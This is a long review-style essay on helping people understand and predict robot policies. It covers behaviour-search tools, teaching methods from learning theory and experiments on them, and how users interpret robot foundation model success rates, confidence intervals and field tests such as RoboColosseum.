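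Zhou and colleagues used RoCUS on simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to cross an area full of obstacles, and they searched for runs that stayed close to a straight line. In these runs, a controller trained on demonstrations mostly passed to the left, although nothing in the task favoured that side. It also kept very close to the obstacles, because the smoothed demonstrations had done so.

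In the other task, an arm with seven joints had to reach under a divider on either side of a table. One controller often failed, and a search for its most successful attempts found targets only on the left. The arm had less room to move on the right, so the researchers made the controller keep the arm farther from the divider. It then worked much better on both sides. Engineers had designed this controller by hand and could change a setting, whereas a learned policy might need retraining.

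RoCUS measures what the robot does, so it can reveal a failure even when the policy gives that failure a reassuring value. But someone must first think of the behaviour to search for and realistically describe where the robot will work. If nobody includes mattresses among the possible obstacles, RoCUS won't find the mattress either. Zhou and colleagues say that the tool helps people build better mental models, but their evidence is what they found with it themselves. They did not compare the judgements of people who had seen its results with those of people who had not.

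### Policies trained on images and language

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Huang and colleagues' entropy rule, which looks for states where the policy is certain, may select the wrong moments for these models. *DiVeR* (2026) samples several actions from such a model in each state and measures how much the model's internal representations of them differ. In its examples, the samples are similar while the arm moves through empty space and vary more just before it grasps an object. It therefore treats greater variation as a sign that a state is critical.

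The difference probably comes from training. Huang and colleagues rewarded their policies for acting randomly whenever it did no harm, so the policies were certain only when the choice mattered. A policy that only imitates demonstrations gets no such reward and may be most certain during routine movements, so clips of its lowest-entropy states could show routine movements such as an arm crossing an empty table.

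Research on language models also uses the reversed rule. *CARL* (2025) defines the critical states of language-model agents as those with high entropy, where several actions seem plausible. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a language model and a further-trained version of it differ precisely where the original is uncertain. If robot policies behave the same way, a developer could use the old policy alone to predict where retraining is likely to change it. All three papers use the selected moments to improve the software, not to inform people.

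A policy's certainty about its next movement can also be a poor guide to whether it will complete the task. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested four of these models on simulated tasks, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. They measured confidence as the average probability of the actions the model selected. In the runs they followed over time, confidence matched the success rate best around the middle of the task and less well towards the end. A robot that has knocked over the bottle may still be certain about its next movement. *CalVLA* (2026) reduces the mismatch by training the policy's confidence on whether attempts succeeded, and *VLAConf* (2026) estimates the chance of success from the model's internal features. Both methods are meant to make the confidence itself more accurate, but either might also be a better basis for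 choosing clips.

According to *I-FailSense* (2025), a system called RoboMD trains a program by trial and error to find the conditions in which a robot's manipulation policy fails. Its purpose is similar to that of RoCUS, but it looks specifically for failures.

No published study seems to have shown people the critical states of a vision-language-action model and then tested when they would take control. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) has people watch two robot policies attempt the same simulated task side by side. Viewers must first get at least eight of ten test comparisons right. They then describe what each robot did before picking the better one. The comparisons are meant to rank the policies, not to test whether viewers can predict what a robot will do next.

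In *REALM* (2025), people worked with a robot that used its own uncertainty to ask for help. Lights near its gripper showed what kind of help it needed, with white meaning none. Seven of ten participants preferred this system to the alternative they tried. The paper suggests that future versions could let people take over on their own initiative, in case the robot is mistakenly confident. Until then, a supervisor who looks up only when the lights change colour could miss a confident mistake, such as letting go of the vase too early.

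## Teaching people a robot's policy with chosen examples

People who can predict what a robot will do don't have to wait for a signal, such as its lights changing colour. In *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, Booth, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers could teach people to make such predictions by using theories that have worked in schools. They reviewed 35 papers on human-robot teaching and found that none presented its examples in the order that one of these theories recommends. The review includes no experiment. Other studies have tested related ideas with videos of a robot arm and with simulated agents on a screen, but their participants never met a physical robot.

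### Borrowing from a familiar case

According to analogical transfer theory, people make sense of something unfamiliar by comparing it with something they know. They think of a known case, called the base, match its parts to those of the new thing, and check the conclusions they draw from the match.

For a robot arm, the obvious base is a human arm. The gripper corresponds to the hand, and the joints to the wrist, elbow and shoulder. A person usually reaches for a nearby bottle without moving the shoulder much, so an observer who uses this base will expect the robot to do the same. If the robot turns mainly at the shoulder, the prediction is wrong even though every part matched. *How to Understand Your Robot* (2021), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, suggests this may be why people in the HERB experiments had trouble learning the less natural motion.

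A robot's shape can also mislead people about how it can move. Many delivery robots look like small cars, but some robots have wheels that let them move in any direction. A pedestrian who expects such a robot to move like a car may feel safe standing right beside it, and the robot could then slide sideways into them. The review notes that sideways movement would be less surprising in a more human-looking robot, since people can step sideways, but that matching the details of the movement to people's expectations would still be difficult.

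Booth and her colleagues recommend guiding people to a suitable base for comparison instead of letting them choose one. For an arm that turns mainly at the shoulder, a trainer might tell new staff to think of a crane, which swings its boom round before it lowers the hook. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a hint helps.

Another recommendation from the theory is to show cases side by side so that people can match them part by part. The review cites studies in which mathematics students learned more from seeing examples together than one after another, and negotiation trainees learned more from comparing two cases than from studying each separately. The trainees gained most when they had to describe what the cases had in common. Amitai and Amir's clips follow this principle by showing two agents acting differently from the same starting point. In another reviewed study, people watched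 a robot's trajectories one after another and then had to rank them from memory, which the researchers listed as a limitation.

### Four steps with one bottle

According to variation theory, people notice a feature of something only when they have seen it vary. Someone who has only ever watched an arm turn its shoulder before its wrist has no particular reason to notice the order, and may pay attention to the speed or the height of the gripper instead. Teaching based on the theory therefore has four steps, each of which changes some things and keeps others the same. The table shows these steps for an arm that turns its shoulder first when it reaches for a bottle.

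| Step | What the person sees | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The arm reaches several times for the same bottle in the same place | Whether it always moves in the same way |
| Contrast | The bottle stays where it is, and a second video shows an arm that turns its wrist first | That the order of the joints distinguishes this arm from others |
| Generalization | The shoulder-first arm reaches for bottles in other places, for a can and around a box | That the order stays the same when the task changes |
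| Fusion | The bottle, the obstacles and the order of the joints all change from one video to the next | How to recognise and predict the motion under ordinary conditions |

*How to Understand Your Robot* adds that people can sometimes skip contrast. Someone who already knows that the order of the joints matters can learn directly from seeing the arm reach for different targets, but someone who doesn't should see the contrast first.

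By this account, the HERB experiments used only generalization, because participants saw one way of moving with the bottle in many places. The Frogger study used only fusion, because the situations and the agents changed together. Booth and colleagues think this could explain why some of the study's summaries confused viewers and others misled them.

The same steps could teach people what a robot can and cannot do. To show when a gripper fails, a trainer could change only the width of a vase's neck and keep the vase's weight, its position and the lighting the same. But the trainer would have to know that the width matters, and is less likely to know this when the policy is learned. According to the review, variation theory doesn't specify which features to vary, and finding out will take a lot of experimentation.

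A contrasting example shows something the robot never does. In MIT News' *How to help humans understand robots* (2022), Serena Booth said that people need negative examples "to understand what the robot is not". The wrist-first video is one such example, and it needs a clear label because a viewer could otherwise conclude that the arm moves in both ways. A video of the arm dropping a vase is different because it shows a mistake that this robot sometimes makes and that the viewer should expect to happen again.

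### What the review argues and what it tested

Booth and her colleagues mostly chose influential or closely related papers from leading conferences. They decided which of the four steps each paper had used, although its researchers had not been thinking in those terms. These decisions are open to disagreement. For example, the review classes the HERB examples as generalization, but a later paper with three of the same authors describes them as partly repetition.

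A different classification might change the count slightly, but even a perfect count would show only that nobody had tried the full sequence. The evidence that the sequence works comes from classrooms. In one study the review cites, students who practised on varied geometry problems needed less effort and did better on new problems than students who practised on similar ones. Learning how a robot arm moves is different from learning geometry, because a worker next to a robot may never find out that a prediction was wrong, while a student can check a proof.

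The nearest evidence from robotics comes from an experiment on robot learning by Bajcsy and colleagues, in which people corrected an arm by pushing it. The robot learned more effectively when it treated each push as a correction of one feature of its movement, such as its distance from the table, than when it adjusted all features at once. According to the review, people should also benefit from seeing one change at a time.

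In one example, the review argues that showing a worker the limits of a robot's reach would make the worker too careful, because the robot rarely goes that far. Varied examples of its usual movements would give a more accurate picture and let the two work closer together. But half of the participants who stood beside HERB after watching such examples were closer than was safe, so a worker needs to know both where the arm usually goes and how far it could go.

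### Adding contrast

*Varying How We Teach* (Horter, Glassman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, modelled on Dragan and Srinivasa's, that tested one of the four steps. It used videos of a Franka Panda, a robot arm mounted behind a table, which could reach for a target in three ways. One was the natural motion from the HERB experiments. In the other two, the joints turned one at a time, starting from the wrist in one and the shoulder in the other. Participants had to learn the wrist-first motion, which the researchers expected to be the hardest to predict.

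One group saw no examples. A second watched 14 wrist-first reaches, each to a different target. The third watched a wrist-first and a shoulder-first reach side by side for each of seven targets, with a label showing which was correct. Both groups with examples saw 14 videos. In each of six test situations, participants had to pick the robot's motion from videos of all three kinds.

| Examples | All six situations | Positions seen in the examples | New start or end positions |
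|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | – | – |
| 14 correct reaches | 52.4% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| 7 correct reaches, each beside a wrong one | 70.2% | 65.8% | 72.4% |

Participants who had seen no examples chose the natural motion 89.9% of the time. They had no way of knowing the right answer, so their low score measures how strongly people expect natural motion.

The improvement from contrast was statistically significant for new positions (*p* = 0.01) but not overall (*p* = 0.08). Both results come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. The usual two-sided tests would give about 0.02 and 0.16. The analysis of new positions also seems to count each participant twice, once for new starting positions and once for new targets, which makes the result look stronger than it is. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment is preliminary, as Horter and colleagues say.

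Another, simpler explanation for the improvement is that the contrast group had already seen the shoulder-first reach labelled as wrong. That reach was one of the two wrong answers in every test situation, and the group that saw only correct reaches had never seen it. A test with a wrong answer that was new to both groups would show whether contrast helps people understand the motion or only helps them reject the shoulder-first reach.

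Rejecting one alternative policy can still be useful, for instance when a developer retrains a robot arm and the people who work beside it mainly have to unlearn the old motion.

### Choosing the example that will surprise the viewer

Horter and her colleagues compared the robot's motion with that of another program. Michael Lee, Admoni and Simmons at Carnegie Mellon University instead compared it with what the viewer expects. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they assume that people who watch a robot try to work out what it is rewarded for. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning.

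Their main example is a simulated robot that delivers a package across a grid. It loses 1 point for each step and 3 for crossing mud, and gains 3.5 for recharging its battery. Viewers know that these three things affect the score, but not by how much. Suppose they see the robot take two extra steps to avoid some mud. They can conclude that crossing the mud loses at least as many points as two steps, because otherwise the robot would have gone straight through.

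For any demonstration, the program writes this conclusion as

*w* · (μrobot − μexpected) ≥ 0

Here *w* is the list of points for mud, recharging and steps. One μ counts how often these occur on the robot's actual route, and the other counts how often they occur on the route the viewer expected. In the example, the robot's route has one fewer mud crossing and two more steps than the expected route, so −*w*mud + 2*w*step must be at least zero. With *w*step = −1, *w*mud is at most −2.

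The program then chooses demonstrations as follows:

1. It starts with every set of points that the viewer might believe in, given that they probably expect each step to cost something.
2. It draws a sample of these beliefs.
3. For every demonstration it could show, it works out which route a person with each belief would expect.
4. It compares these routes with the robot's actual route and finds out which beliefs the demonstration would rule out.
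5. It shows the demonstration that would shrink the set of remaining beliefs the most, removes the beliefs that no longer fit, and starts again from step 2.

The selection stops when no other demonstration would rule out any more possibilities. Suppose a viewer has seen the first detour and might believe that the penalty for mud is 2.5, 3, 5, 8 or 10 points (these numbers are invented).

| Length of the detour | Who expects the robot to go round the mud | What the robot does | Beliefs ruled out |
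|---|---|---|---|
| 2 extra steps | Everyone | Goes round | None |
| 4 extra steps | Those who believe 5, 8 or 10 | Goes through | 5, 8 and 10 |
| 9 extra steps | Those who believe 10 | Goes through | 10 |

The program picks the four-step detour because the robot's choice would surprise people who hold any of three of the five beliefs. A demonstration that everyone predicts correctly teaches them nothing new, even if it is typical of the robot's behaviour.

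The group's earlier method, from *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compared the robot's route with routes that differed from it by one move and then continued in the best possible way. Such a route might go round the mud at first and through it later, which nobody would expect from a robot with a consistent aim. Lee (2024) points out in his thesis that inverse reinforcement learning also does not account for how hard a demonstration is for a person to learn from. Both methods therefore favoured demonstrations that resembled the previous one and had little clutter.

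### Better on hard tests, worse on easy ones

To compare the two methods, Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online and kept 212. Participants learned about agents in three grid worlds from five to seven demonstrations each. The objects appeared as plain coloured shapes, so nobody could guess from experience that mud was bad. Participants then drew the route they expected the agent to take in six new layouts of each world.

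The new method made no significant difference overall (*p* = 0.49). On the hardest layouts, participants who had seen its demonstrations drew the best route 44% of the time, compared with 37% for those who had seen the older method's. On the easiest layouts, they did worse, drawing it 83% of the time compared with 90%. They also reported more mental effort.

The loss on easy layouts came from the version of the method that did not introduce the features gradually. Half of the participants in each group saw a gradual introduction, for example mud and steps first, then recharging and steps, then all three. With it, the new method scored 91% on easy layouts and 45% on hard ones, compared with 75% and 42% without it. The researchers suspect that their first few demonstrations differed too much from what people expected. A surprising example may rule out many beliefs in theory but still confuse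 a beginner.

The study also produced a way to predict which questions people will get wrong. The program rates a question's difficulty by estimating what share of the beliefs a viewer might still hold would lead to the right answer. Participants drew the best route in 86% of the layouts rated easy, 71% of those rated medium and 40% of those rated hard. They were also less confident about the harder ones. A trainer could use this measure to test people on the situations they are most likely to misjudge.

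### Testing people along the way

A fixed set of demonstrations can't adjust when someone misunderstands one of them. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) therefore added tests between the lessons. If a participant drew a wrong route, the program showed the right one, gave a simple extra demonstration of the point they had missed and tested them again. If they were still wrong, it kept testing and correcting them until they got it right.

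The program also needed a more flexible model of the learner, because a wrong answer can contradict the program's earlier estimate of what the person had learned. The model keeps many beliefs the person might hold, each with a weight. After a demonstration or an answer, beliefs that fit it keep their weight, and the others lose more weight the worse they fit. A belief that has lost weight can therefore recover if later answers support it.

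The study compared this full version with one that only tested people and showed them the right answers, and one that only gave demonstrations. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three. The analysis covered 204 people, 68 in each group, who learned about the delivery robot and an agent that can pick up a skateboard to travel with less effort.

The main measure was regret, the number of points a participant's route loses compared with the best one. For example, if going through mud loses 3 points and going round it loses 2, a participant who sends the robot through the mud has a regret of 1. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and answers, and 0.24 with the full version. Regret was 43% lower with the full version than with demonstrations alone (*p* = 0.027), but the group with tests and answers did not differ significantly from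 either of the others. Most of the improvement came from the harder skateboard world, where the full version reduced regret from 0.62 to 0.33.

Participants did not notice the benefit. The three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the agent (*p* = 0.41). They correctly felt that they understood the delivery robot better than the skateboard agent, so they could apparently tell which policy was easier. In the skateboard world, people who had tests and answers but no extra demonstrations found the teaching less usable than people who had no tests. Several said they wanted more demonstrations. Choosing a teaching method by asking learners which they prefer might therefore lead to a less effective choice.

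### Explaining someone else's mistake

Mathematics teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong solution and ask them to explain and correct it. In some classroom studies, the benefit appeared only in a later test. Narayan (2025) tried this method for teaching people the policies of two simulated agents. One drove a taxi that delivers packages across a four-by-three grid, and the other was the skateboard agent. Admoni co-supervised the thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, which appeared online in August 2026.

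All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations and were tested on the same layouts between lessons, but the tests took three forms. The 14 people in the control group drew the route they expected the agent to take. Another 13 did the same and explained their reasoning. The remaining 12 saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then drew and explained the route they thought was right. For each layout, the thesis used the most common wrong route from participants in Lee and colleagues' research. Everyone who answered incorrectly saw the right route next to their own.

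Participants then predicted the agents' routes in new layouts, straight after the lessons and again 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan measured how many of the predicted routes were the best possible, and how far the rewards of the others fell short of the best (their regret). Participants also rated how much each demonstration or test had improved their understanding, and how taxing they found the learning.

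The results supported none of the six hypotheses. The form of the test did not significantly affect the number of best routes, either immediately (*p* = 0.528) or a day later (*p* = 0.873). It also had no significant effect on regret or the two ratings. In the immediate test, people did much better in the taxi world than in the skateboard world.

The abstract nevertheless says that the findings suggest better retention. On average, the two groups that wrote explanations drew slightly more of the best routes the next day than at first, while the control group drew fewer. But these differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.590 for best routes and 0.234 for regret). Only 30 people came back, including eight of the 13 who had explained their own reasoning, and those who returned may have been more interested in the task. The thesis says that a proper test would need at least 20 people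 per group, and perhaps 40, so it leaves open whether wrong examples help.

It also does not contradict Horter and her colleagues' result. Their participants saw the wrong motion next to the right one during the lesson, whereas Narayan's saw the wrong route after the demonstrations and had to find the error themselves. Under variation theory, the contrast would come first, and participants in neither experiment went through all four steps.

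The written explanations also helped check the assumption behind Lee's method. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly reasoned about how many points the agent would lose and when a detour was worthwhile. One wrote about "testing my theory of green's value", green being the disguised recharging station. Only two mostly copied what they had seen. Those who reasoned about points generally predicted the agents better, perhaps because this kind of reasoning works or because people who are good at such puzzles tend to use it. The grid also makes such reasoning easy to adopt, since it contains little to think about except a few coloured shapes that gain or lose points.

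### From a grid to a learned policy

These grid worlds are far simpler than a kitchen. Each has three features, the agent always takes the best route, and the program has the exact point value of everything. Disguising the objects also removed the analogies that people bring to a real robot, which can mislead them, as when they expect its arm to work like their own.

A policy trained to imitate demonstrations has no list of points for the program to teach. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes policies that learn from paired observations and actions, and notes that they may use information internally without exposing it in a form that another component can interpret. Without that list, the program can't work out which beliefs a demonstration would rule out. Engineers could estimate points from the policy's behaviour, but people would then learn an approximation, which might fail in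 the unusual situations where they need it.

The objection applies less to the other methods. Contrast requires only two recordings of the same situation, and the second can come from an earlier version of the policy. Testing and correcting people requires only a record of what the robot did. Narayan's way of finding common mistakes could also replace the calculation in Lee's method. A developer could ask 50 people what they expect the arm to do in each of 100 recorded situations, then teach new users with the recordings that most of the 50 got wrong. This would require no access to the policy's internal values, though it would cover only the situations someone had recorded.

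Repeated examples would also matter more with a learned policy. A viewer would need to see the robot reach for the same vase several times to know how much the next reach could differ. In the grid worlds, watching the same route twice adds nothing, because the agent never varies it.

Lee's method also assumes that everything the robot does is deliberate, and better estimates of the points would not fix this. If an arm drops a vase, the program would treat dropping it as scoring at least as well as carrying it safely. The method's demonstrations therefore can't teach people how often the grip fails.

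## Reading the success rates of robot foundation models

Developers usually tell people how often a robot fails by publishing its success rate, which is most useful when it was measured on the task the user has in mind. A robot foundation model is a large policy trained on data from many tasks, and often many robots, that users can instruct in ordinary language. Users will ask for things on which nobody has tested it, so the published rate often won't cover their task, and a failed attempt can break something they own.

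*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people without robotics training interpret these rates. It gives the example of a robot putting a vase on a shelf. If the robot nearly always succeeds, its owner can leave it unsupervised. If the success rate is low, the owner can watch closely, teach the robot or not ask it to do the task. An owner who knows that the robot may drop the vase can also be ready to catch it. Participants watched videos of real robots in the main experiment and stood near a real robot arm in a smaller one.

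### Sixteen household tasks

The researchers took 16 tasks from published tests of three systems that control robot arms. The tasks included closing an oven door, stacking cups and lifting an orange out of a bowl. Success rates ranged from 20% to 100% and averaged 66%. Eleven of the 16 rates came from only five attempts each.

For each task, participants read the request and saw a picture of the robot ready to start. A box gave them up to four kinds of information. The table shows what the box could contain for the request to move a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door. The last column gives the share of participants who agreed at the end of the study that each kind of information was useful.

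| Information | Example | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's estimate of its success rate | 1 in 5 | 79% |
| Robot's estimate of how it may fail | Trying to pick up something other than the tea | 63% |
| Measured success rate on a similar task | 4 in 5, for a can of soup | 84% |
| Observed failure on a similar task | Grasping the can, then stopping | 71% |

Each participant saw all 16 combinations of this information, from none of the four pieces to all of them, each with a different task. They rated statements from 1 to 5, including one about feeling comfortable with the robot doing the task in their own home. Then they watched a video of an attempt, randomly a success or a failure, with the odds set by the robot's measured success rate. The researchers recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101, after excluding those who did not finish or repeatedly misread the information.

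The estimates were the measured results for the requested task, which the researchers presented as the robot's own predictions. The study therefore shows how people use estimates that agree with the test results. Getting a robot to produce such estimates for a new task is an open research problem.

### Comfort and accuracy

People were more comfortable with the robot when its success rate was higher, as the researchers had hoped. Getting more information made them feel better informed, but the amount of information accounted for only about 1% of the variation in comfort. Descriptions of failures did not make them more comfortable, which makes sense because learning that a robot may drop a can is not reassuring.

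Participants rated how much they trusted the robot. They did not have to decide whether to give it a task, and they did not pay for anything it broke, so the experiment did not measure reliance.

The researchers inferred predictions of success or failure from responses to the statement "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task", rather than asking for them directly. They counted agreement as a prediction of success and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure. When participants could see the estimated success rate, these predictions matched the outcome in the video 61.9% of the time. None of the other three kinds of information significantly improved accuracy.

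Judging by the 16 published rates, someone who always predicted success would have been right about 66% of the time. Predicting success only when the rate was above 50% would have raised this to 76%. But the low score doesn't show that participants misread the numbers. A person who understood every rate but said they were confident only when it was at least 80%, which is a reasonable standard for a task involving a vase, would have scored 67%.

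Sheidlower and colleagues also suspect some overconfidence, because the estimated success rate averaged only about 76% when participants were most confident. But the choice of tasks limits what this can show. Only one task had a rate above 80%, and the eight highest rates averaged 82.5%, so even very cautious participants could not have produced an average much above 82.5%.

### Estimates and measured results

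In their comments, 31 participants preferred real data and 30 preferred the robot's estimates. Eighteen said they trusted the estimates and 11 were sceptical of them. People who preferred real data called it evidence of what the robot had done, while others liked the estimates because they were about the task itself. Some used both, including one participant who said an estimate below 70% "felt iffy" and who turned to the similar task when there was no estimate.

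Nineteen people said that the value of the real data depended on how similar the two tasks were. Three members of the laboratory, who did not know what the study was about, had paired the tasks by the skills they seemed to require. The pairs look sensible, but the success rates within them often differ widely. The same system moved the can of soup to the refrigerator in four of five attempts but succeeded with the bottle of tea in only one of five.

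Across all 16 tasks, the success rate on the similar task differed from the rate on the requested task by an average of 30 percentage points. Someone who ignored the similar tasks and always guessed the overall average of 66% would have been off by only 19 points on average. Yet participants rated success rates on similar tasks useful more often than any other kind of information. Soh and colleagues had found that people's trust carries over between similar tasks, but their robot was scripted, so it had no real success rates to compare that trust with. These figures suggest that trust carried over in this way can be badly misplaced.

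The gaps are probably somewhat exaggerated, because rates based on five attempts vary a lot by chance, and in nine of the 16 cases the results for the similar task came from a different robot system. A developer who compared tasks within one system, with more attempts, might find similar tasks a better guide.

### What else people wanted to know

When the researchers asked what other information would help, 38 people wanted more of the same four kinds of information, which was the most common request. Many also asked about the robot's strength, dexterity and sensors, and eight wanted to know how fast it worked. Thirteen wanted real results for the requested task itself, and eight wanted to watch the robot try it repeatedly. Others asked how bad a failure could be, what it might damage and whether the robot could recover. One participant wanted to know how the robot had done "in different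 environments or settings".

In the second experiment, 14 people watched an arm put cans of soup on a shelf in a university lobby. It usually succeeded, but sometimes it missed the can, pushed it into the shelf or dropped it. The arm ran a policy trained only for this task, not a foundation model. Participants found all four kinds of information useful, with no significant differences between them. Their concerns were more concrete than those of the online group. They asked how much space the robot would take up, and one worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the robot's presence, because the experiment had so few people and used one task instead of 16.

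The researchers recommend that developers report both the most common failure and the worst one. Two robots with the same success rate can be very different to live with if one fails by leaving a vase where it was and the other by throwing it on the floor.

### Eight successes in ten attempts

Participants in the study saw results in the form "4/5 times, or 80% of the time", with nothing to show how uncertain they were. Suppose an arm sets down a vase safely in 8 of 10 attempts. Its true success rate, the share it would achieve over a very large number of attempts under the same conditions, could be much higher or lower than 80%. A standard way to calculate the plausible range is the Wilson interval:

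(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share of successes, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For the vase, the formula gives (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or 49% to 94%.

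| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 20 of 25 | 80% | 61% to 91% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77% to 82% |

In Chen and colleagues' scoring, leaving the wine glass to the robot was worthwhile if the robot's chance of success was above 75%. All five success rates in the table are above 75%, but only the last result rules out a true rate below that. Even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of 72%, according to *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which prints the interval for every possible result of ten trials.

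Comparing two robots takes even more attempts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 attempts with each policy. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated tests, used ten attempts per task but recommends at least 100, and warns that its results for single tasks are coarse indicators. With a physical robot, someone has to put the objects back after every attempt, which helps explain why published tests on real robots are often so short.

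The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but *Physical AI* points out that they may not be if they share a setup or an operator. Ten attempts on one afternoon with the vase in nearly the same place may give a user little more information than three or four would. The interval is also meaningless if someone has picked which attempts to count, as with the selected clips of the vase.

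### When the published figure stops applying

More attempts make a success rate more precise, but only for the conditions of the test. *UniW(A)M* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for its robot tests and states that the intervals hold only for the evaluated model and task setting. An owner cannot tell from a thousand attempts with one vase on one table what will happen with a different vase on a different table.

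Anything that changes the camera images or the wording of the request can change what a learned policy does. A clear vase has a fainter outline on camera than a painted one. Evening sun can put a bright reflection where an edge would normally appear. "Put the vase away" and "Set the vase on the shelf" mean the same to the owner, but they are different inputs, and the training data may have included only one of them. People hardly notice such changes because they rarely affect how well a person does the job.

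*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) adds to the list the camera's position, the height of the table and the starting positions of the robot and the objects. Policies often fail outside the conditions they trained on, but testing every combination is impractical. Five vases, four kinds of lighting and three ways of phrasing the request make 60 combinations, and testing each one ten times would take 600 attempts. The paper therefore proposes a method that picks the combinations from which testers would learn the most.

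Instructions can greatly affect how well a robot performs. *π0.7* (2026), from the developer Physical Intelligence, presents a robot foundation model that had no demonstrations of loading an air fryer. When someone simply asked the robot to load a sweet potato into one, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better with step-by-step instructions. A success rate measured with that kind of coaching would not apply to an owner who makes a single request and leaves the room.

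### Tests in unfamiliar places

The largest recent test of these models outside their developers' laboratories ran from 17 September to 28 October 2026. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. At each site, an evaluator made up a task with the objects at hand. Two systems then attempted it in turn, and the evaluator did not know which was which. Five of the eight systems were vision-language-action models, and the other three were general-purpose AI systems (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). None of them was trained on the task.

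Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, such as stacking, opening and closing, and using tools. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category. Together, the systems succeeded 30.7% of the time on tasks that the evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10. The evaluators recorded these ratings along with the results, so watching two robots fail may have made some tasks seem harder. The figures also depend on what the evaluators thought to ask the robots to do, which may differ from what owners would ask.

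In another part of the project, the researchers first trained the five vision-language-action models on 100 demonstrations of each task, then gave each model 25 attempts per task. π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded 84% of the time with a Franka arm and 93.6% with a pair of smaller arms. On unfamiliar tasks with the Franka arm, it had ranked last of the five. The researchers recorded the demonstrations in the same place and with the same robot as the tests, so these success rates may not hold in another kitchen. With a humanoid robot, all five models failed every task.

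Averages over several tasks also hide large differences between tasks. With the Franka arm, one model opened a drawer in every attempt but never got a marker into a pen holder. Another put the marker in the holder 88% of the time but never opened the drawer. Their averages were 41% and 54%, and an owner who saw only those figures could not tell which tasks each model did well.

A low rate can also mean different things. One model got a laptop lid nearly closed in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it fully in only seven, a success rate of 28%. The owner could have pushed the lid down the rest of the way. Another model's rate for putting a cup in a drawer was 0%, but it made only one attempt before the evaluators stopped the test for safety and counted the other 24 attempts as failures. The descriptions of failure that Sheidlower and colleagues' participants valued would have distinguished these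 cases.

Evaluations in this field vary in how independent they are. Several of the RoboColosseum researchers also helped develop MolmoAct2, which outperformed the other four vision-language-action models in all six categories. Hiding the systems' identities from the evaluators makes favouritism less likely, but it doesn't affect decisions such as which data the models train on. An earlier project, *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), ran blind comparisons of seven policies at seven universities, and some of its researchers had also helped build the policies. It found that a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks ranked the policies less accurately than comparisons on tasks the evaluators chose freely.

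π0.5 has done badly on fixed tasks too. *StarVLA-α* (2026) gives its success rate as 12.7% on 11 tabletop tasks from RoboChallenge, a public platform for testing models on real robots. The paper's own model scored 33.6%. The published success rates of this one model therefore range from 0%, with the humanoid robot, to about 94%, depending on the robot, the tasks and the training beforehand.

### What the developers' videos disclose

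Developers' own pages give a much more favourable picture. Physical Intelligence shows π0.7 peeling vegetables, folding laundry and making espresso. The RoboColosseum results don't contradict this, because Nguyen and colleagues tested the older π0.5. But to judge what the robot would do at home, a viewer needs to know how the company made the videos.

The page's captions identify which air-fryer clips show the robot with spoken coaching and which show it working alone after further training on the coaching instructions. The page also calls the clips of other tasks "a selection". The text does not give the playback speed or the number of attempts the company filmed for each clip. Physical Intelligence states that it fine-tuned its latest model, or gave it additional training, for the challenges in its "Robot Olympics" videos of December 2025.

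Another developer, Generalist, puts "All videos 1x speed, fully autonomous" on its home page. That rules out sped-up film and remote control, two practices Rodney Brooks warned about, but Generalist doesn't say there how many takes it needed. For its GEN-1 model, Generalist also shows robots doing the same task hundreds of times in a row for hours. Long recordings make failures much harder to hide if they are uncut, but each recording still shows only one task in one place.

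Such disclosures may not help viewers much. In Nakajima's survey, captions about remote control and computer-generated images barely improved people's estimates of what robots could do. For the videos on these pages, the amount of preparation for the task matters more than either practice, and it is easy to miss. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports separate figures for different amounts of preparation, which are in the table beside the RoboColosseum results.

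| Who ran the test | Preparation for the task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight systems | None | At most 13% in any category |
| Generalist, GEN-1.5 | A demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% |
| Generalist, GEN-1.5 | Brief training on 5 minutes of data | 83% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, π0.5 | Training on 100 demonstrations | 84% and 93.6% |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | Longer additional training | 99% or more |

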